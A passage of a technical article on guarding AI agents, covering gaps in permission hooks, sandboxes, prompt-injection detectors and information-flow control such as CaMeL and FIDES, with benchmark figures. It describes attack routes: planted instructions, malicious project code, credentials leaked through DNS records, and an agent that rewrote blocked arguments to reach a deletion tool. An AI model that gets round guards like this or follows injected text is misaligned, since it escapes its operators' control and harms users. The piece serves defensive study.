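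The 36.4% miss rate has a similar problem, because it is an average over attack commands that Li generated from templates, and an attacker doesn't pick commands at random. An attacker who finds a form that the blocklist misses can use it every time, and *m*₁ is then close to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even point moves from one harmful action in 12,200 to one in about 33,500. Chen and Lin's results suggest that such forms are easy to find for most blocklists.

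Even without an attacker, a miss rate measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. Anthropic's miss rate for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is 17%, but in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a stress test from April 2026, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions in clean-up tasks. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agents edited files directly, and the classifier didn't evaluate those edits.

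An operator who cannot estimate *h* can compare the worst cases instead. An attacker might cause a fail-closed guard to hold every action, for instance by steering the agent towards commands that the guard cannot parse. In the example, that costs at most $2 per action, whereas each harmful action that gets past the blocklist costs $5,000. The fail-closed guard has the better worst case only if its miss rate stays near zero when an attacker searches for gaps in its model.

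## Where does a fail-closed guard still let harm through?

A fail-closed guard can still let harm through if an action never reaches it, its software has a fault, its model is wrong or incomplete, or someone uses a permitted action to do harm.

### Actions that never reach the guard

A fail-closed guard cannot block an action that never reaches it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore list complete mediation alongside fail-safe defaults among their design principles. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give its wording as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means every route from the model's output to an effect on the machine or the network must pass through a check.

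Developers can easily leave a guard off one of the tools an agent can use. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes adding a hook to keep a coding agent away from an application's configuration. The agent edited two source files without passing through the hook, because Eisele had attached it to a tool that writes files and the agent used one that applies patches. The policy allowed both edits, so nothing looked wrong until Eisele read the list of tool calls.

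Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools. On the next attempt, the hook blocked a permitted edit because it couldn't find the tool's arguments where the documentation specified. This false denial was obvious immediately, whereas the earlier gap in coverage had produced no symptoms. The hook still didn't cover shell commands, which can also edit files.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured gaps of this kind. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a new process, or a task handed to a scheduler. They also describe eight arrangements of checks. One has no check at all, and the others place checks in a gateway that relays tool calls, in the agent's own software, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Their software, guardscope, tests an arrangement as follows:

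1. It sets up an agent with a guard and sends an action that the guard must deny. The test continues only if the guard refuses the action and logs the refusal.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions without a language model, so that every run is the same.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens.
4. The software compares the sensor's record with the guard's log. It labels each action "checked", "bypassed" or "prevented", where "prevented" means that something other than the guard's policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

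Permission checks in the agent's software, combined with a gateway, covered seven of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, used the network directly or accessed credentials, took effect unchecked. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Using both arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together.

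These figures don't estimate how much of a real agent's work escapes its guard, because the researchers chose the actions, and those actions use only four of the 15 paths. The conclusions about the other 11 come from analysing the designs. According to that analysis, five of the paths aren't covered by any check outside the kernel, including background processes that keep running after the call that started them. Checks inside the kernel can cover more actions, but they have less information for judging each one, because a kernel record contains file names and network addresses but not the tool or session behind them.

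Claims of complete mediation deserve some suspicion until someone has counted the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents whose author originally claimed that it mediated all 123 paths. The author later built a tool to list and test the paths, found that 43 of 59 were mediated, and withdrew the claim.

A guard can check every command the model issues and still miss what the agent's own software does. In one trial, Li routed all of Codex's shell commands through ShellPlan. But when Codex started, before the model had requested anything, it ran git, which launched a program specified in an untrusted project's settings. This happened outside the sandbox, and ShellPlan could not check it. Li had to change Codex's setup on the machine to prevent it.

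A safer approach is to close every route except the guarded one. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a sandbox in which an agent cannot directly open the files in its own workspace. The agent can load its own program, a key and some system libraries, but otherwise it can only contact a broker, which checks and records each request. Reading files through the broker is slower, but if the designers forget a route, the agent's attempt to use it fails, and somebody is likely to notice.

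### Faults in the guard's own software

A rule that refuses unreadable commands works only if the guard detects that a command is unreadable. Jing's gate once allowed a command that failed to parse because the step that expanded the command discarded Bash's error code, which left the gate with no target to check. Jing made that step report the error. Over a series of changes that included this fix, wrongly allowed commands in the test adapted from Windows fell from 42 to 30.

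Another fault stayed hidden because a cautious rule happened to compensate for it. The gate sent any action without a file path to review. When Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print text, a test case containing a recursive deletion changed from "ask" to "allow" because the gate had failed to extract the deletion's target. Jing kept the relaxed rule except when an argument appears to contain a path.

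Jing used mutation testing to check whether the tests would catch such faults, putting 50 deliberate defects into the gate's rules one at a time and rerunning the tests after each. A defect counted as caught if it changed a verdict or the reason given for one. Reasons matter because a guard can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason and then fail on a slightly different case. An earlier round that compared only verdicts missed six defects that affected only the reasons. Comparing the reasons as well caught five of them.

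The final tests caught 46 of the 50 defects. Three of the four survivors revealed missing test cases:

- No case depended on one particular program being on the list of privileged tools.
- No case distinguished the most specific matching folder from the least specific one when zones overlap.
- No case had an agent declare a target through a symbolic link.

The fourth defect to survive the tests affected how the gate handles wildcards, so whether the tests caught it depended on which files were on the test machine. Deleting one decoy file raised the score from 92% to 94%. These percentages measure how sensitive the tests are to defects, not the share of attacks the gate stops.

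Tests also need harmless cases to expose a guard that refuses everything, so Jing included valid input in every set of tests that feeds the gate broken input. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) shows how misleading attack figures can be without harmless cases. Joos and Pradel used Llama Guard 4, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, to screen a coding agent's tool calls. The guard reduced attack success from 99.41% to 11.47%, nearly the best result in the study. But without an attack, it blocked 71.57% of tool calls, and the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks.

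ShellPlan's formal proofs cover a model of the software, so the code can still contain mistakes. Li reviewed three successive versions line by line and compared their behaviour with Bash's.

| Audit round | Defects found | Of which affected security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second round found more defects than the first, so one thorough review was not enough. In the mode that permits writing, the remaining security defect lets a command change a repository's settings if somebody has prepared a folder in a particular way. Li then tested 52 commands that might trigger code planted through such settings. Bash ran the planted code for 20 of them, while ShellPlan ran it for none because its other checks stopped the commands.

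A guard can also handle errors badly and still fail closed. In a stress test of 1,000 attempts, another program repeatedly swapped a folder for a link leading outside the project while ShellPlan tried to write to that folder. ShellPlan stopped with an unhandled error 741 times but never wrote outside the project.

Whether a call goes through when a guard fails also depends on how the guard connects to the agent. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard of the same name with several agent harnesses, using the same decision code in each. In DeepSeek Harness, the guard can block a call, and it does so if its own check fails. In OpenCode, it only records its findings, so a call goes ahead even when the guard correctly decides to deny it.

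The researchers ran 12 scenarios involving business tasks such as refunds and clearing out a mailbox. Agents made the targeted call at least once in all 12 scenarios on OpenCode and in two on DeepSeek Harness. Enforcement probably explains some of this difference, but the comparison is poor because the instruction introducing each scenario's content reached the agent only on OpenCode. The targeted call also wasn't necessarily an attack. In one of the two DeepSeek Harness scenarios, it was a legitimate message to the intended recipient.

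Guards can also stall. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a time limit on the guard then either lets actions through unchecked or halts legitimate work.

### Programs that do more than the model describes

Test runners are particularly difficult for a guard's model, because they are meant to run whatever code a project contains. The pytest runs that broke the read-only policy in Li's tests were ordinary development work, but an attacker can put malicious code in a project's test files.

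Joos and Pradel tested this by combining 85 harmful goals with ordinary bug-fixing tasks. They delivered each goal in four ways, three of which appear in the table below: an instruction planted in the task description, a tool that does its advertised job but also secretly does harm, and project code that runs when the agent runs the tests or imports the project.

| Guard | Planted instruction: attacks that succeeded | Malicious tool: attacks that succeeded | Malicious project code: attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
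|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.65% | 100% | 100% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 20.00% | 63.53% |
| Drift | 34.12% | 100% | 100% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 42.35% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 7.06% | 72.94% |

Drift checks whether each tool call fits a plan for the task. Running the tests fits the plan, so Drift missed every attack hidden in a tool or in the project's code. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls. It stopped most attacks in project code, mainly because one rule blocked every use of Python. Because of that rule, the agent also submitted mostly untested code. In runs without an attack, AgentSpec blocked about a quarter of the tool calls.

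AgentSentinel monitors running programs but reacts only after an event has happened, and 24 attacks did their full damage before it killed the process. AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's own system, intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out. Fixed rules handle the common requests, and a language model decides whether the others are necessary and safe for the task. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to an average task.

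Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded against AgentBouncer, mostly because the attacker's goal was a step that isn't clearly malicious by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Two succeeded because AgentBouncer reuses earlier decisions. In one run, it had allowed a harmless read and extended that permission to a whole system folder, and the permission later covered a read by the malicious tool.

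A guard's model of the machine can also be incomplete. In Jing's experiments, the results log was in a folder that the test scripts could write to but the side-effect detector didn't monitor. During a run without the gate, one script emptied the log, destroying 47 rows, and another added a forged entry. The detector recorded no effect from the script that emptied the log. A guard's rules and records should therefore be stored where the agent can't change them.

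A model can also leave out delayed effects. Zhang and colleagues recorded an effect on OpenClaw about 25 seconds after the tool that caused it had finished, and their monitoring had no corresponding event.

A guard that applies its policy perfectly can still let harm through if the policy is incomplete. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for agents' permissions, with a decision core whose functions have proofs in Lean. It acknowledges that the guard cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy, and that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the guard correctly follows its address lookup rule.

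### Permitted actions put to a harmful use

Sometimes each step does only what the guard permits, but the steps are harmful together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent following maintenance instructions to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address system. Both steps are routine, but the value is really a credential for the server, and whoever controls the domain can read it. In a similar test without AGATE, agents on two platforms copied a dummy value from a file into a simulated DNS update.

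AGATE tries to detect this by recording text the agent has read and looking for it in outgoing calls. It also counts only approvals that come from the operator or from the harness's own approval process, so a claim written in a file that the user has approved a refund does not count as approval.

Matching text can miss harmful calls and block harmless ones. In the mailbox scenario, AGATE blocked a request, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and was able to call the simulated tool for permanent deletion because the new text no longer matched what it had read. Legitimate work also involves copying text, and AGATE denied at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

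An agent is a confused deputy when attackers manipulate it into misusing its legitimate access. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that isolation alone cannot solve this problem, because the agent never exceeds the access it was given. In their example, a setup guide from an untrusted source tells an agent to install a script that git will run before each commit. Many real projects need such a script, so refusing it would break legitimate work, but allowing it could leave an attacker's code in the project.

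KAIROS has a "defer" verdict for these cases, which applies the change to a temporary copy that only the agent can see while the agent keeps working. In the example, the agent later makes a commit, and the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but KAIROS blocks it. A language model or a person then reviews the record and discards the script, so it never reaches the user's files.

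Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks with KAIROS, compared with 82.7% without a guard. A strict version that immediately refused anything it couldn't verify using the policy had about the same attack success, but agents completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks.

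Only some effects can be held for review. File changes can stay in a temporary copy, and KAIROS can hold a network request if the agent doesn't need the reply, but a request that fetches information needs a decision before it leaves the machine. The reviewer is another weak point because it is a language model, and the record it reads may contain text written by an attacker. KAIROS limits the damage by letting the reviewer decide only on effects that the policy defers.

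### What a sandbox adds and what it misses

A sandbox is useful against all of these failures because its limits apply to whatever runs inside it. If a test runner starts malicious code, the sandbox can block that code's network access even though the guard received only a request to run the tests. However, a sandbox needs complete mediation as much as a guard does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that protection is incomplete if the agent can reach an unrestricted shell, helper tools outside the sandbox, or an unfiltered communication channel.

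In Jing's comparison, the gate prevented all 25 harmful effects, while the AppArmor profile failed to prevent eight. Jing points to the profile's inability to protect folders that it lets programs write to, and to the difference between judging a path and judging the object it leads to, which matters when a file has more than one name.

This doesn't show that a gate is generally better than a sandbox. Jing wrote the gate's rules, and the gate could read each script's text before the script ran. A script that assembles its commands as it runs would be harder for the gate to judge, but the AppArmor limits would apply to it in the same way. AppArmor prevented 17 of the 25 effects without analyzing the scripts' text, which makes it a valuable second layer.

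Not every coding agent comes with an operating-system sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, reports that Claude Code's sandbox was optional in July 2026 and that OpenCode and Mistral Vibe had none. In those two products, a harmful command that the guard wrongly allows runs directly on the user's machine, unless the user supplies a container or similar isolation.

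### Why approval must never loosen the sandbox

If the guard and the sandbox both always apply, a harmful action causes harm only if the guard allows it and the sandbox fails to contain it. If the guard's approval switches the sandbox off, every harmful action the guard allows causes harm, however good the sandbox is.

In Li's tests, Codex's allow rules let 39 commands run without the read-only sandbox that would have kept them from making lasting file changes.

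The sandbox should also stay in place after a person approves an action. Someone who approves a test run probably hasn't read all the code the tests will execute. If approved work needs wider access, such as to install a package from the internet, the operator can open the sandbox to the one address or folder it needs and keep the other limits.

Li designed ShellPlan so that its decisions never change the sandbox around it. In the Codex trial, however, ShellPlan ran its commands outside Codex's sandbox, under a low-privilege account. The trial therefore tested the guard without that second layer, and anyone who copies this setup should put a sandbox around ShellPlan.

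## Can free text be guarded in the same way?

A guard can admit a shell command because the shell has a grammar and people can describe what each program's options do. The emails, web pages and documents that an agent reads have nothing comparable. "Forward this report to the finance team" is an ordinary request if the user types it, but a prompt injection if a stranger plants it in a web page. The words are identical, so no grammar can accept one and reject the other. This problem is separate from undecidability, because the text alone doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

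Documents also often contain legitimate instructions, such as installation steps. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a test of classifiers that received documents without the user's question. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a prompt-injection detector, flagged 90.0% of the malicious documents but also 69.0% of the harmless ones.

### How text filters work

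Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort guardrails for language models by whether they use rules, trained classifiers or another LLM.

Rule-based filters compare text with fixed patterns or measurements. One early filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a passage is, which catches attacks containing gibberish but not attacks in ordinary prose. GitHub Next, which built *Canary*, a gate that screens untrusted text before an agent reads it, found that text-matching patterns were too brittle and raised too many false alarms.

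A trained classifier is usually a small neural network that has learned from labelled examples. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that answers a written question about the text, much as CARE's judge does for commands.

### Does a trained detector still enumerate badness?

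A trained classifier is arguably just another list of bad inputs, with examples in place of rules. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a good test of this argument. Liu ran fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on the output that tools return to agents. To collect harmless output, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that changed as an attack.

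The detector PIGuard is the clearest case because its developers published its training data. That data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

However, PIGuard had not simply memorised attacks. Liu found none of the BIPIA attacks behind the 95.1% figure in its training data. That data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu put InjecAgent's attacks inside the output of a simulated shop's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. A blocklist of the 53 attacks would have caught every output containing one of them and none of the rest.

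The argument is therefore partly right. A trained detector can recognise new attacks, but mainly in the kinds of text it was trained on. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on tool output containing planted instructions, and none of the benchmarks' attacks appeared in the training sets that Liu searched.

A classifier can give unfamiliar text any score, so it doesn't automatically pass such text as a blocklist does. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

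Retraining a detector on new examples can create new false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes retraining Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on attacks hidden in several kinds of text. By the third pass through the training data, the detector caught 79.5% of ordinary injections in Wikipedia text, up from 24.5% after the first. But its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. The detector seems to have learned partly to treat Wikipedia's style as a sign of an attack.

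Some detectors also react to individual words, much as a word list would. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite guard flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one suspicious-looking word and 10.62% of those containing three. Another detector, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of them.

The wording of the question given to an LLM judge can affect which attacks it catches, much as training data can for a trained classifier. Liu asked whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One judge caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack involving code, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so a broader question might have caught more.

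### Recent detection and false-alarm rates

Liu's results from October 2026 show how much a detector's performance can vary between benchmarks. The three detection columns use thresholds that give a 1% false alarm rate on each benchmark. The last column uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless tool outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
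|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

The LLM judges, based on older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks.

Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, but detection rank on one benchmark only weakly predicted detection rank on the other. An operator can easily measure false alarms by running a detector on the agent's own harmless tool output.

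*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 9,175 web pages containing injections and a clean copy of each page. Most of the injections came from real websites. On the HTML versions, GPT-6 Astra caught about 96.5% of the injections but flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%.

The researchers' own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, caught about 98% and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. They had trained it on other pages from the same collection, so Liu's findings suggest it may do worse elsewhere. The collection may also favour detectors in general, because it probably lacks attacks that current models don't recognise. The researchers used a classifier or text patterns to find candidate pages for its real injections, and kept a page only if the votes of several language models agreed that it contained one.

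Detection also depends on the page's format. It fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack when the same pages were in Markdown. A guard should therefore read a page in the format the agent will use, just as a command checker should parse a command the way the shell does.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections a model followed during a task were ones the same model flagged when asked separately. This supports running detection as its own step.

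Chen and colleagues also found that attackers who can revise an injection after each failure get past detectors far more often than fixed tests suggest.

### Failing closed on text

A text guard can abstain and escalate the text when a classifier's score is in the middle range, much as CARE does with commands. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged about three quarters of the attacks and 20% of the harmless outputs at a threshold of 0.5. At the higher threshold that limits false alarms to 1%, it flagged only 2.1% of the attacks. If the guard escalated everything between the two thresholds, somebody would have to review about 19% of all harmless outputs, and about a quarter of the attacks would still pass because they score below 0.5.

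Abstaining works only if scores move towards the middle when text is unfamiliar. The score of 1.00 for "Password updated." shows that they don't always. An unfamiliar attack can also get a score near 0, and a rule based on the score alone will let it through.

A guard also needs a rule for when an LLM judge doesn't answer. In the web-page tests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 42.0% of the HTML pages with injections and 18.2% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues' figures imply the following results for a guard that relied on it:

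| Treatment of a non-answer | Injected pages stopped | Clean pages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Let the page through | about 52% | about 5% |
| Block the page | about 94% | about 24% |

Failing closed makes this judge much safer, but the agent loses almost a quarter of the harmless pages.

Canary is a more deliberate attempt to fail closed. An operator writes a policy that defines harm, and three inexpensive models read the text separately. The models have no tools and can answer only "harmful" or "harmless". Ordinary software counts the votes and blocks the text unless at least two models answer "harmless", so it also blocks the text when no two votes match.

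GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. They included changes to software packages and conversations containing prompt injections. The best three-model combination missed four harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a more expensive model, missed three on its own and also blocked no harmless ones, so the main benefit of voting was getting close to that accuracy with cheaper models.

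Canary's default block can take effect only if a reply is missing or invalid, because with three valid votes and two possible answers, at least two votes always match. Canary therefore fails closed on a fault, but two models that misunderstand a text can still vote "harmless" and let it through. If all three had to answer "harmless", any disagreement would block the text. Letting the models answer "unsure" would also help, if they recognised when they were unsure.

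### Languages the guard was not tested on

A text guard can also keep a registry of human languages and refuse any language in which nobody has tested its classifier. There is some evidence that accuracy varies by language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports how many attacks three versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught in an English and a Russian collection:

| Model | English attacks caught | Russian attacks caught |
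|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 71% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66% | 52.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 68% | 63.5% |

All three did worse in Russian, but the collections may not be translations of each other, so the Russian attacks may be harder. Both collections contain only attacks, so they don't show whether Russian speakers also get more false alarms.

For many languages, a guard's developers would have too few attacks to test it on. In *BrowseSafe++*, English appears on 7,206 of the 9,175 injected test pages, Hindi on 82, Thai on 28, Turkish on 27, Bengali on 13 and Swahili on one. By the same arithmetic as for approvals, ruling out a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence takes 59 attacks without a miss. Developers therefore couldn't use these pages to rule out that miss rate for Thai, Turkish, Bengali or Swahili, even if the guard caught every injection.

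Under a fail-closed rule, people who work in those languages face most of the false denials, because the agent can't read their documents. If the guard fails open instead, they may get weaker protection than English speakers. Chen and colleagues don't break down accuracy by language, so their study can't show how large either problem is.

The guard would have to identify the language of each passage, not just the page's main language. In 24.4% of the page pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, the injection and the page had no language in common, and most of those injections were in English. A less drastic response to an unsupported language would be to let the agent read the document but block consequential actions afterwards.

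### Restricting what the text can cause

That response doesn't require anyone to decide whether the text is hostile. It is a simple form of information-flow control, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as governing how data may influence later computation and who may receive it. The guard labels data by its origin and permitted readers, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call.

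Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Priya, Alex's manager. In one of the emails, a stranger tells the agent to send Alex's private messages to an outside address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), would handle the task with two models and an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these parts.

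1. A planning model reads Alex's request and the tool descriptions, but not the emails. It writes a short program in restricted Python that fetches the emails, has them summarised, and sends the result to Priya.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the emails and tags each one with its source and permitted readers.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, summarises the emails. The interpreter stores the summary with tags derived from all three emails.
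4. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the recipient and the tags against the security policy.

The stranger's instruction can't add another message, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the emails.

Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work through a similar email task. For Alex's request, the steps would be:

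1. The conversation starts with a "trusted" label because it contains only Alex's request and the developer's instructions. The planning model asks to read the three emails.
2. FIDES labels the contents of the emails "untrusted" and stores them in variables. The planning model sees the variables' names but not their contents.
3. The planning model asks an isolated model to summarise the variables. FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
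4. The planning model asks to send that variable to Priya. FIDES allows this because the choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted conversation. The policy permits an untrusted message body.

If the planning model opened the emails itself, the conversation would become untrusted, and FIDES would then refuse to send the message.

Both systems also need to check who may read the summary. Suppose only Alex and Priya may read one email, and only Alex and the stranger may read another. Only Alex may read both, so a strict rule would stop the agent from sending Priya a summary of the two. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example policy for team messages that avoids this problem. The agent may send the message if the conversation is trusted, since the user can be assumed to have intended it. If the conversation is untrusted and a recipient isn't among the permitted readers,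 a person decides whether to send it.

Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. For example, Alex might want a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. CaMeL's program can cover both cases in advance. With FIDES, the isolated model can answer yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, but an attacker could still cause the wrong choice.

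### How much security costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the last column comes from separate runs with attacks.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
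| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zeros depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and an operator wouldn't have that information in advance.

Hiding text in variables let FIDES complete some tasks that policy checks would otherwise have prevented, but it still completed only about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so FIDES could probably complete more tasks with current ones.

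*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while Claude Fable 5's was only 1.5% without CaMeL and GPT-5.5's was already zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's use of fixed attacks, since participants in a large red-teaming competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

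On another benchmark, involving industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent saw any data. If a tool's result shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow paths already in its program.

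Some legitimate tasks conflict with the security rule. In one kind of AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these tasks because the file is untrusted, and it would still block them with a more capable model. The user would have to approve the action or state in the request what the agent may do.

### Where information-flow control falls short

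The remaining attacks on CaMeL all succeeded because one agent put untrusted text into its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Alex's summary could cause this problem if the first agent passed it to a separate email agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. It reduced attack success to zero for all five models but lowered task completion on the industrial benchmark by another 3.2 points on average.

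A more basic problem is that tools may go unlabelled. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers in May. This version treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, its output can influence any action, so FIDES fails open on that tool. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted instead, which would be safer, but every unlabelled tool could then block later actions.

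A label can also be wrong. GitHub's server for agents labels files in private repositories "trusted", although those files can contain text copied from outside. Microsoft's experimental support in GitHub's Copilot CLI covers only selected tools so far.

Labels can also disappear when an agent saves text to a file and reads it later. In FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues attach labels to files so the labels persist across commands and sessions.

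Neither system stops every leak. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call, but an observer may learn something from which tools the agent chooses to call. CaMeL's interpreter can similarly leave a value labeled as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models these indirect flows and can prove, for an example email task, that an injection cannot change the message's subject or body.

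The stranger's email can still corrupt Alex's summary. The isolated model might leave out an important message or repeat a false statement, and the agent would still be permitted to send the result to Priya. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but the agent then couldn't summarise a stranger's email for anyone. A text detector is useful as an extra filter, because an injection it misses can mislead Priya but cannot give the stranger control of the agent's tools.
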